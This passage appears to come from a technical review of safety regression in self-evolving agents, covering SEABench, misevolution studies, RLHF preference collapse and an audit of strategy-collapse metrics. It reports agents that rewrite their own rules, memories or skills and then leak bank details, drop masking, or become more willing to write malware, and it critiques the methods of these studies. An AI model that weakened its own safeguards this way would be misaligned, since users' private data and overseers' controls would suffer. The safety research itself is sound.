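*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for safety regression in a personal assistant. The assistant works for a fictional user whose records, including email, calendar, bank and health records, fill 89 linked files. The benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five learning tasks followed by five safety tests.

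In the learning tasks, the user makes ordinary requests but presses for more efficiency, completeness or consistency. The user never asks the agent to weaken a safeguard. The agent gets up to three attempts at each task. It sees a judge model's verdict on whether it completed the task and can rewrite parts of itself in response. The judge also scores safety, but the agent never sees that score, so all the feedback favors finishing the task.

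In each sequence the agent can change only one part of its harness, which Das and colleagues call an evolution surface:

- **Controller:** the policy and procedure files that the agent reads with every task. One agent wrote itself a permanent rule to include the user's insurance member ID in all benefits paperwork.
- **Memory:** the rules for what to keep, retrieve and compress. One agent told itself to present reconstructed facts without a disclaimer.
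- **Tools and skills:** reusable procedures. One agent wrote a trip-planning skill that masked booking references only if the caller switched masking on.

Das and colleagues then freeze the agent and run the safety tests, each of which has a safe solution. They run the same tests on a copy that never adapted. They attribute a failure to adaptation if the adapted agent fails, the unadapted copy stays safe, and a judge model rates the failure's link to an earlier update at least 4 out of 5. These criteria link the failure to the learning phase as a whole. Attributing it to a particular rule would require rerunning the adapted agent with only that rule removed, which they leave to later work.

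A program searches for safety tests that the adapted agent fails and the unadapted agent passes, revising each test up to five times. Across three models and all the versions tried, the adapted agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unadapted agents failed 833 (24.3%), a regression of 7.9 percentage points. Both agents failed on 591 attempts, only the adapted agent on 514, and only the unadapted agent on 242.

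Chance alone would almost never produce a gap between 514 and 242. But the significance test doesn't correct for the search, which was designed to produce this gap, so the 7.9 points probably overstate the regression in ordinary use. In one test, the user asked the agent to send a friend a casual dinner update that included member IDs and "the specific banking details". The adapted agent complied and included the account number. It had lost a safeguard, but few users would write that request.

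On the 720 tests that the search finally selected, the adapted agents failed 316 times (43.9%) and the unadapted agents never did. The unadapted agents had no failures mostly because the search looked for tests that they passed. The 316 failures are more useful for comparing models and surfaces.

| | Failures in 240 tests | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
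| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |
| Tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Controller | 93 | 38.8% |
| Memory | 89 | 37.1% |

Memory had the lowest average failure rate of the three surfaces, but results varied widely between models. Kimi failed 70.0% of its memory tests, the highest rate for any combination of model and surface, and Grok failed 18.8%, the lowest, which leaves 18 failures in 80 tests (22.5%) for Luna. Without Kimi, the failure rate is 20.6% for memory and 42.8% for the other two surfaces together. Failure rates differed little by type of harm, at 40.6% for privacy violations and 45.0% each for invented facts, weakened safeguards and information carried into the wrong context.

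Task completion on the 720 tests rose from 35.7% to 47.2%. It rose by 2.5 to 33.8 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and surface. In the ninth, Kimi with tools and skills, it fell by 12.5 points because the new tools worked badly on other tasks.

This rise makes the main result harder to interpret. If the same completion rates held for all 3,435 attempts, there would be 0.68 violations per completed task both before adaptation (24.3 / 35.7) and after it (32.2 / 47.2). The calculation is rough, because those rates come only from the selected tests and an agent can break a rule without completing its task. Still, the published totals don't rule out that adapted agents broke rules more often largely because they got further through their tasks. A test-by-test table of completions and violations would show whether this was the case.

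### Where the harm enters

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that turns harmful without anyone intending it. They looked for it in four parts of an agent.

**Model weights.** Every model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. Safety declined gradually in the two models tracked over 200 training steps. A subsequent round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

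**Memory.** After a coding agent stored strategies from ordinary programming work, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter, so the regression is 45 points measured by refusals and 20 points measured by harmful successes. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not rules reduced the harmful successes to 13.1%. In a simulation of the customer-service agent that links refunds with good ratings, safety collapsed at round 60, after one unreasonable refund had earned a high rating, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

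A program that optimised a coding system's workflow cut the system's refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three answers and combined them, favouring the most detailed one. When the request was to write malware, the most detailed answer tended to be the most harmful.

In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on eight models created a tool for one task and reused it on another where security mattered. On average, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. That rate is high, but the researchers report no run of the second task without the stored tool, so it does not show that reusing the tool made the agents less safe.

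In the later paper *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at stored skills. They let agents learn from a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except the skills, and then gave the agents three harmless tasks in a new session. For a skill to do damage, the agent has to write an unsafe procedure, retrieve it later and follow it. They recorded each step separately. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them and 15 caused harm.

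When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones during learning, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe after purely harmless practice, but they tested the agents on harmful requests, whereas the new session contained only harmless ones. Harmless practice may make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request without making it cause harm when given a harmless one.

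Mao and colleagues also compared defences on one of the agents, which allows a comparison of the two violation rates on real data.

| Defence | Harm per attempt | Tasks completed | Harms per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 0.10 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% | 0.08 |

SafeEvolve, the paper's own method, removes unsafe passages from skills and retires skills that cause harm. It has the lowest harm per attempt, but SecureClaw, a set of security rules for the agent, has less harm per completed task. Each row covers 150 attempts, of which 6 were harmful with SafeEvolve and 7 with SecureClaw. SecureClaw's lead in completed tasks is much larger than this difference of one.

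Adaptation does not always reduce safety. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a simulated household agent stored lessons about hazards. Its score for completing tasks safely dropped at first because it sometimes acted too early, such as by turning off a tap before the cup was full. It then learned when to act, and the score climbed to 42.2% by episode 60. This agent was learning about safety itself, whereas SEABench's agents received feedback only on task completion.

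### Adaptation or a longer prompt?

An agent with stored experience usually reads a longer prompt, and length alone can change how it behaves. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports tests in which researchers padded agents' prompts with irrelevant text. Refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others, and many agents also became less capable. The largest changes came with tens of thousands of tokens or more, far more than a few short memories add.

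Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the stored experience and lengthening the system instructions by the same amount. These are the shares of harmful requests carried out, averaged over five models.

| Tests | Before adapting | With stored experience | Longer instructions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

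Length accounts for 1.4 points of the 12.2-point increase on the browser tests and none of the increase on the household tests. However, these figures may understate the effect of length, because GPT-4o wrote the added text as further details, clarifications and constraints, which could have made the agents more careful. Agents also became less safe as they retrieved more memories, but more memories also make a longer prompt, so this result doesn't settle whether length is the cause.

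A better control would fill the memory slot with irrelevant notes of the same length and format. Testers would run the same snapshot on the same tests with its real memory, with this filler and with no memory. Then

V(memory) − V(none) = [V(memory) − V(filler)] + [V(filler) − V(none)].

The first bracket is the effect of what the agent learned, and the second is the effect of length. Lin and colleagues include a run with the learned material switched off but no filler run, so their comparison gives only the total of the two effects. SEABench compares adapted with unadapted agents and also has no filler run, so its 7.9 points could include some effect of length.

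Length can't explain every case. The self-trained models had no memories in the prompt and became less safe because their weights changed. The fault in the trip-planning skill was a line of code that left masking off by default. For stored memories, Zhao and colleagues' control suggests that content is a more likely cause than length, though a control using neutral filler would provide stronger evidence.

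### One severe failure

A violation rate counts every failure equally. Among Das and colleagues' examples, the dinner message with the bank account number counts the same as a case where the trip-planning skill left booking references visible in an internal summary but masked them in the version meant for sharing.

Suppose an agent commits 10 minor violations in 100 tests before adapting. In 100 tests afterwards, it commits 5 minor violations and deletes a customer's records. Its violation rate has fallen from 10% to 6%. A severity-weighted rate multiplies each violation by a weight before averaging across tests. If a minor violation counts as 1 and the deletion as 100, the average rises from 0.10 to 1.05. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, but any weight above 5 for the deletion would show a regression. Testers should publish that break-even weight so that readers who disagree about severity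 can judge for themselves.

A worst-case figure covers only the most serious outcomes. The simplest is the severity of the single worst failure, which rises from 1 to 100 in this example. The average severity over the worst tenth of tests, which rises from 1 to 10.5, is steadier because it depends less on one event. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of average to measure forgetting.

Neither figure helps if the severe failure never occurs during testing. When testers see no severe failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. With 720 tests, that limit is 0.42%, which would still allow about 42 severe failures in 10,000 tasks. A search like SEABench's can find such failures with far fewer tests than random sampling, but it can't estimate how often they would occur in use.

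## Preference collapse as the loss of minority preferences

A model can keep its accuracy and safety record but stop giving answers that many people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer "tell them" when asked whether to tell a friend a painful truth, and 40% prefer "keep quiet". A model trained on their judgments may answer "tell them" 98% of the time. An accuracy score does not measure this change because neither answer is wrong.

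This is preference collapse in its first sense: after training on human preferences, a model gives the less popular answer far less often than people prefer it. (Liu's Preference Collapse Index measures something else, the narrowing of an agent's choice of strategies.)

### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. They have it write pairs of answers, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. The developers then train a reward model to score answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. They adjust a copy of the reference model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Without the penalty, the copy tends to learn to write answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Direct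 preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut meant to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y and r(y) is the reward, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the model matches the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

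π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to sum to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about paired comparisons, relates rewards to people's preferences. If a share p of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the reward for answer 1 minus the reward for answer 2 is ln[p/(1 − p)]. A 60/40 split gives a difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

### How 60/40 becomes 93/7 or 98/2

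Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out what this means for two answers when β = 1. The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times the share of people who prefer it. If the reference gives "tell them" 90% of the time and 60% of people prefer it, the trained model gives it with probability

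(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 93%.

The trained model ends at 60/40 only if the reference model starts at 50/50. If the reference model starts at 10/90, favoring the less popular answer, the trained model gives the more popular answer 14% of the time. This bias can suppress a majority preference as well as a minority one.

Training cannot change a reference probability of 0 or 1, because zero times any preference is zero. Language models seldom reach exactly zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps some probability on every answer that the reference could give. But that probability can be far lower than the share of people who prefer the answer. If the reference gives an answer 1% of the time and 60% of people prefer it, the trained model gives it about 1.5% of the time.

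Developers usually choose a much weaker penalty than β = 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the typical range at 0.01 to 0.1 and show that the optimum is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β),

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Training therefore raises preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With an even reference and β = 0.1, the 60/40 split becomes 0.6¹⁰ against 0.4¹⁰, or about 98/2. An 80/20 split becomes 99.9999/0.0001. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

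The two results are the same formula at different values of β. This table shows how often the trained model gives the answer that 60% of people prefer.

| Reference gives it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |

No single β would produce 60% in every row. The first row needs β = 1, the last needs about 0.16, and no positive value works for the middle one.

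Repeated training has the same effect as a weaker penalty. If developers use each trained model as the reference for the next round and people's preferences stay the same, the powers from each round add up. Ten rounds at β = 1, starting from 50/50, also end at about 98/2. Developers who keep retraining a product on user ratings could reach that split without choosing a weak penalty.

Both papers attribute the collapse to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward causes it and that the penalty only limits it. The formula supports this second view on amplification, since a stronger penalty lowers the exponent. Xiao and colleagues also prove that a 51/49 split becomes 100/0 with no penalty. However, the penalty does add the reference model's own bias.

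Both derivations assume that the rewards reproduce people's preferences as the Bradley–Terry model describes, that the model being trained can represent any distribution of answers, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training may satisfy none of these assumptions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where answers are rewarded only as right or wrong and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution. It predicts qualitatively that a weak penalty then pushes the model towards very few outputs.

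### Measuring the loss

The most direct measure is the distance between the model's shares and the population's. A simple version is half the sum of the absolute differences, which for two answers equals the difference in percentage points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also works. Both need survey data or some other record of what people prefer.

Two other measures, entropy and a count of distinct answers, need only the model's outputs. The table applies these to the 60/40 question, replacing the raw count with the chance that both answers appear in 16 attempts.

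| Model's shares | Distance from 60/40 | Entropy | Both appear in 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60/40 | 0 points | 0.67 | almost 100% |
| 93/7 | 33 points | 0.25 | 68% |
| 98/2 | 38 points | 0.09 | 24% |
| 40/60 | 20 points | 0.67 | almost 100% |

As with strategy weights, entropy stays the same when the majority and minority swap shares (last row). The count depends heavily on the number of attempts, so it means little unless the tester reports that number.

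All of these describe what a model does when nobody asks for a particular view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, also measure steerability, which is whether an instruction can still bring out another view. They ask the model a two-option question twice, telling it to answer from a different perspective each time. The question counts as steerable only if the model gives the answer matching the perspective the higher probability both times. A model that says "tell them" by default but argues well for keeping quiet when asked has lost much less than one that can't make that argument.

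### Evidence from trained models

Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on a public set of human preferences. They had each model write pairs of answers and compared its relative probabilities for the two with the reward model's preferences. The average KL divergence between them was 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT, where zero is a perfect match. They then changed the training objective to reward variety directly, among answers that the reference model was reasonably likely to give. That lowered the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68, so more than half of the mismatch remained. (An earlier version without the restriction to likely answers made OPT produce unreadable text.)

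For Llama, the better match had lower entropy (0.79 against 1.05), so entropy alone would have favored the worse match. The comparison is also between individual texts, not the views they express. A text's probability shrinks with every added word, so a long answer can look nearly impossible next to a short one even if the model often expresses the same view in other words.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage at which diversity disappears. They tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt, and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the untuned model's diversity.

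| Version | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity by imitating examples from two other models, before any training on preferences, so the formula above can't explain that loss. Instruct's 23-point drop under DPO fits the formula better. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning without a penalty and kept nearly all its diversity, but its rewards came mostly from automatic checks, which don't favour the more popular of two correct answers. It was also much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

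On some tasks, variety of wording and variety of meaning moved in opposite directions. For short stories, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety of meaning, yet its answers still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence, and they caution that varied outputs are not the same as a range of perspectives.

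Dierking and colleagues tested the range of perspectives more directly. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, and the questions cover six pairs of values. Each training method produced 12 copies of a model, one for each side of each pair. They kept about half of the questions for testing. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 after it learned to imitate one side's answers. Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can tell which answer belongs to which side.

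| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the trained side's answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The 100% is expected because the training examples contained only one side. The loss of steerability was unintended, and it extended to work and family questions, which the researchers had kept out of training. The last column shows that further training on only recognition questions restored steerability and left the default mostly in place.

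The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words, and they could still argue for views they no longer picked from a list. When they were told to take the side opposite to their training, their scores fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side.

Dierking and colleagues got a weaker result when they repeated the experiment with opinion polls from the Pew Research Center. They chose political questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Before any one-sided training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. So failing to recognise the other side's answer can't fully explain the lost steerability.

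To test what happens to a minority whose preferences are in the data, Dierking and colleagues ran RLHF with a share of the preference labels flipped. With an extremely weak penalty (β = 0.001 in the notation used here), flipping a quarter of the labels had no visible effect on the models' default. They favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. With 45% of the labels flipped, they favoured it on 70%.

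Their reward models also suggest why the calculated figures may be too extreme at ordinary penalties. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75/25 split implies a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10, but the median learned gaps were only 0.03 to 0.26. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, while a gap of 1.10 multiplies them by 59,049. The reward models had very little training, so larger ones may come closer to the theory. With unanimous labels and β = 0.1, the trained side won on only 57% of questions. The models mostly stayed on the side they had favoured before, as the formula predicts when the reference outweighs the reward.

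These RLHF results are less certain than the imitation results. The test compares the probabilities of the two answer letters, and at β = 0.1 the models put only 13% of their probability on those letters. Dierking and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes mode collapse as a model's tendency to concentrate on a single solution. It can occur even where people have no preference. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. If several answers earn the same maximum reward, putting all the probability on one of them earns as much as spreading it among them, so the reward does not preserve variety. Lanchantin and colleagues measure variety as the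 number of different names divided by the number of valid outputs.

A model can also lose minority preferences without obvious mode collapse, for instance by phrasing the majority's view in many different ways. To detect this, testers have to group the answers by view before counting them.

Model collapse comes instead from training on text that earlier models generated. Karouzos and colleagues summarise it as the gradual disappearance of rare cases. Suppose a model gives an answer 2% of the time and developers train its successor on 100 of its outputs. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the successor gets no example of that answer. This can happen without human preferences or a reward, but preference training can speed it up, because a view that has fallen from 40% to 2% of outputs is much more likely to be missing from the next set of examples.

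### An arithmetic question, a moral question and two synonyms

Developers want some narrowing. The table shows the formula's results for three questions with invented preferences, using β = 0.1 and an even reference.

| Question | People's preferences | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is 17 × 6? (102 or another answer) | 70/30 | 99.98/0.02 |
| Should you tell a friend a painful truth? | 60/40 | 98/2 |
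| "Begin" or "start"? | 55/45 | 88/12 |

The formula treats all three groups alike, although the 30% made a mistake, the 40% hold a considered view and the 45% hardly care.

Convergence is justified for the arithmetic question. Xiao and colleagues ask for a match with people's preferences only where no single answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much narrowing is harmless in this way by recalculating diversity using correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% for maths. For two sets of programming problems, it was 38% and under 10%, and most of the loss came from removing errors.

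However, convergence is justified because the answer is right, not because it is popular. If 70% of the raters had preferred a wrong product, the model would give that product with the same 99.98% probability. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than using a single answer.

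The moral question is a clear case of lost minority preferences. The synonyms are harder to classify. The numbers fit the definition, but the 45% reflects people who would accept either word, so no one's view is lost. The output only becomes less varied, and mode collapse is the better name for that. Slocum and colleagues write that training would choose one of two such synonyms nearly all of the time. That overstates the effect for a 55/45 split at β = 0.1, and an exact 50/50 split would leave the reference's shares unchanged. At β = 0.01, their claim is right for any split with a slight lean.

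### Whether to aim for population shares

Slocum and colleagues offer a way to bring a model closer to the population's shares. They split the penalty in two, with one weight, α, for keeping answers varied and another, β, for staying near the reference. The optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α).

Suppose the reference model chooses between two answers 90/10 and people prefer the same answer 60/40. With β = 0.1, setting α = 1 gives a 65/35 split, whereas ordinary DPO (α = β) gives 99.8/0.2. In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, quality began to fall before α reached 1, so the paper recommends a value between β and 1. The extra variety helped on hard maths problems when the model had many attempts, but ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

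One objection is that a model should not reproduce a 60/40 split in preferences at all. A user who asks for moral advice gains nothing from an answer picked at random in those proportions, and would probably be better served by one answer that sets out both views. Some disagreement is also noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and they accept that much of this may be random error, in which case favouring the majority improves the model. The raters' shares may also be the wrong target, because raters may not resemble users and a popular view may be harmful.

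The objection is right about population shares as a general rule, but a model should still be able to give the other view when a user wants it. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful as long as context overrides it. For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. For questions where several views should appear, they propose that the developer choose the target shares instead of taking them from the votes. The target applies across all questions of one kind, so the model can give the same answer each time someone repeats a question.

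In the paper's formula, the final shares are proportional to (trained share)^(1−w) × (target share)^w, where w runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. A moderate penalty can leave the shares far from the target. If ordinary training gives 98/2 and the target is 60/40, then w = 0.5 yields about 90/10, and even w = 0.9 yields 68/32. In two preliminary tests on Llama, the method moved the answers closer to the chosen target while training still increased the reward on a different pair of values. The method relies on another language model to judge which view each answer expresses, and someone still has to choose the target.

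## Preference collapse as the narrowing of an agent's strategies

An agent's behaviour can also narrow after training, even though its underlying model doesn't change. In strategy collapse, the second sense of preference collapse, an agent's strategy weights concentrate on the strategies its evaluator favours. Because the feedback comes from another model rather than people, the agent may adapt to that model's quirks and drop strategies that suit its tasks better. Most of the evidence comes from Liu, using the loop of act, judge and update described above.

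### Sixteen rounds of feedback

In Liu's main run, DeepSeek-chat writes the answers and GPT-4o evaluates them. The 11 strategies are short instructions placed before the task, such as "Derive from first principles" or "Think outside the box". Three are meant for visual tasks. Half of the 16 tasks have visual themes, but all 16 are text, and neither model receives an image.

Every strategy starts with a weight of 1/11, or 0.091. The run has 16 rounds, which alternate between text and visual tasks. The fixed baseline strategy is "step by step". As before, the update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.08 after a win or 0.96 after a loss, then rescales the weights. No weight may fall below 0.001.

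At the end, "step by step" had a weight of 0.484, and the next-highest strategy, citing evidence, had 0.192. The three visual strategies together had 9.1% of the weight, down from 27.3% at the start.

For n weights that sum to 1, the Preference Collapse Index (PCI), which is the coefficient of variation introduced above, equals

PCI = √(n Σwᵢ² − 1).

With 11 strategies, the PCI ranges from 0 to √10, or 3.16. The squares of the published weights sum to 0.2858, so the PCI is √(11 × 0.2858 − 1) = 1.464, as Liu reports. The comparison values come from the same loop, with verdicts from other sources.

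| Source of verdicts | PCI |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.464 |
| Coin flips (average of 200 simulations) | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-chat judging its own answers | 0.461 |
| Correctness check on text tasks, coin flips on visual tasks | 0.251 |

Liu also defines a multimodal version, MPCI, for agents that do two types of task. It averages the PCI for each type and adds the distance between the two sets of weights:

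MPCI = ½(PCI_text + PCI_visual) + ½ Σ|w_text,i − w_visual,i|.

For the GPT-4o run, the MPCI is ½(1.348 + 1.464) + 0.043 = 1.449. The sum is hard to interpret. If the best strategies for text and visual tasks differed, an agent that always used the best one for each would have the highest possible MPCI, 4.16, even though its choices would be perfect.

Liu treats the high PCI under GPT-4o as largely the result of evaluator bias. That conclusion needs four premises:

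1. The weights are more concentrated than chance would make them.
2. The concentration comes from the evaluator's preferences and not from the design of the loop.
3. Those preferences concern the strategies and not something incidental, such as the length of an answer.
4. The favoured strategy is no better than the ones it displaced.

All four also depend on the published weights having come from the published procedure.

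### The printed rule cannot produce the published weights

This calculation is not Liu's. Under the printed rule, a strategy's weight grows fastest if the agent draws it in every round and it always wins. Sixteen straight wins multiply its weight by 1.08¹⁶, or 3.43, before rescaling, while the other ten weights stay the same. After rescaling, its weight is 3.43 / (3.43 + 10) = 0.26, and the PCI is 0.57. Reaching a weight of 0.484 would take about 29 straight wins.

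The coin-flip baseline doesn't fit the printed rule either. Its average PCI is 0.716, but under that rule coin flips would give about 0.07, and even 16 straight wins give only 0.57.

The update rule in *EPC*, the measurement protocol published later, is a likely explanation. It adds 0.08 to the drawn strategy's weight after a win or subtracts 0.04 after a loss, then rescales the weights. A first win raises a weight from 0.091 to 0.158 under this additive rule, compared with 0.097 under the multiplicative one. Seven straight wins give 0.47 and eight give 0.51, so the additive rule can easily produce a weight near 0.484. Deciding 16 rounds by coin flip gives a PCI of about 0.75, close to the reported 0.716.

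The values for text and visual tasks are also evidence for the additive rule. Undoing one additive win for "step by step" lowers its weight from 0.484 to 0.443 and the PCI from 1.464 to 1.348, exactly the value reported for text. Undoing a multiplicative win gives a PCI of 1.41. The distance between the two sets of weights is 0.041, close to the reported 0.043. The "text" and "visual" figures therefore probably come from the same run, before and after its last round. Liu concludes that visual tasks cause more collapse and suggests that visual judgments are more subjective, but a single verdict could account for the whole difference.

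None of this proves which rule the code used. *EPC* doesn't present the additive rule as a correction, and the archive link in Liu's paper is a placeholder. A follow-up, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), still describes the update as multiplicative. *Contagion Networks* describes a third version of the rule, in which the agent draws two strategies, raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's.

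Liu's first paper also gives conflicting descriptions of how the agent draws a strategy. The text uses the weights as probabilities, but the algorithm first applies a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the weight. With the published weights, the softmax would lower the probability of drawing "step by step" from 48% to 13%.

### More than chance, in one run

If the additive rule is the right one, the GPT-4o result is probably not due to chance, although it comes from a single run of 16 verdicts. Liu repeated the self-evaluation test ten times in the follow-up audit, which is the best guide to how much runs vary. The PCI averaged 0.741 with a standard deviation of 0.195, so GPT-4o's 1.464 is 3.7 standard deviations above the average.

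The repeats undermine two other claims. Liu suggested that self-evaluation preserves diversity because its PCI of 0.461 was below the coin-flip average, but over ten runs its PCI was about the same as for coin flips. GPT-4o produces 2.0 times the collapse of self-evaluation (1.464 / 0.741), rather than the 3.2 times in the headline claim.

Sixteen verdicts also provide little evidence about individual strategies. Three strategies ended with the same weight, 0.060, as they would if the agent had never drawn them. "Visual grounding" has the lowest weight, 0.010. Under the additive rule, two early losses are enough to lower a strategy's weight from 0.091 to 0.053 and then to 0.014. Liu describes the visual strategies as nearly eliminated, but the evidence against visual grounding could be just two lost comparisons.

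### A strategy that competes with itself

The design of the loop gives "step by step" an advantage, because that strategy is both the fixed baseline and one of the 11 strategies the agent can draw. When the agent draws it, GPT-4o compares two "step by step" answers. Only the drawn strategy gains from a win, so "step by step" gains only when it beats another "step by step" answer.

Rescaling can also raise the weight of "step by step" when other strategies lose, but even if they lost all 16 rounds, the additive rule would lift it only to about 0.17 (0.091 / 0.96¹⁶). Most of the rise to 0.484 must therefore have come from comparisons that can't show a preference for one strategy over another.

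The unequal step sizes add to the problem. A win moves a weight about twice as far as a loss, so a sampled strategy tends to gain weight if it wins more than about 36% of its comparisons, which includes one that loses six times in ten. *EPC* justifies the unequal steps as a way to correct mistaken rewards more aggressively than missed ones, but larger steps after wins do the opposite.

Liu acknowledges that noise can favour the baseline strategy and offers the coin-flip simulation, which has the same flaw, as a control. That control works only if GPT-4o's verdicts on two similar answers are like coin flips, but language models often favour an answer because of its position. Liu's first paper reports that the two answers swapped places from round to round, which would cancel such a bias. However, the reference prompt in *EPC* always puts the drawn strategy's answer first. If the experiment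 used that prompt and GPT-4o favoured the first answer, "step by step" would have won most of its comparisons with itself.

A simple remedy is to remove the baseline from the list of strategies. Liu tried this with a different evaluator and found that training on one type of task still affected the other (the next section covers this effect, called coupling). The published results for that test don't include a PCI, so they don't show how much concentration remains without the flaw.

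### Strategy, length or label

Even if the verdicts show a real preference, it might not be for a way of reasoning. The audit examined 60 answers, from six strategies on ten tasks each, and measured their overlap with Jaccard similarity, the share of all the distinct words in two texts that appear in both. Answers written with the same strategy had a similarity of 0.066, and answers written with different strategies had a similarity of 0.061. Liu concludes that the task determines most of an answer's content, and that the agent may be converging on a format more than on a kind of reasoning.

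That conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. Each strategy answered each task only once, so any two answers from the same strategy concern different tasks and would share few words anyway. A better test would have each strategy answer the same task several times and check whether those answers resemble one another more than they resemble other strategies' answers.

Length is another possible explanation. The "step by step" strategy produced the longest answers, averaging 1,428 characters, and had the highest weight. Across the six strategies, the rank correlation between average length and weight was 0.89, above the warning threshold of 0.7 that Liu had set in advance. Across the 60 individual answers, it was 0.219 and not statistically significant (p = 0.093). Liu considers the second figure the appropriate one and concludes that length is not a strong explanation.

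The lower correlation doesn't rule out length as an explanation. All ten answers from a strategy share one weight, while their lengths vary widely (from 45 to 2,509 characters for "step by step"). This variation would weaken the correlation even if the evaluator always chose the longer answer. The correlation of 0.89 isn't decisive either, because it rests on only six points. Neither calculation uses the evaluator's verdicts. Counting how often the longer of the two answers won would test the explanation directly.

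The reference prompt in *EPC* shows the evaluator only the first 300 characters of each answer, together with the name of the strategy that produced it. If the 2026 experiments used this prompt, GPT-4o could hardly have distinguished a 1,400-character answer from a 600-character one, and it would often have missed the end of the solution, where the result usually appears. It would always have seen the label "step by step", however. Hiding the labels and showing the full answers would remove both problems at little cost.

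### Merited and arbitrary concentration

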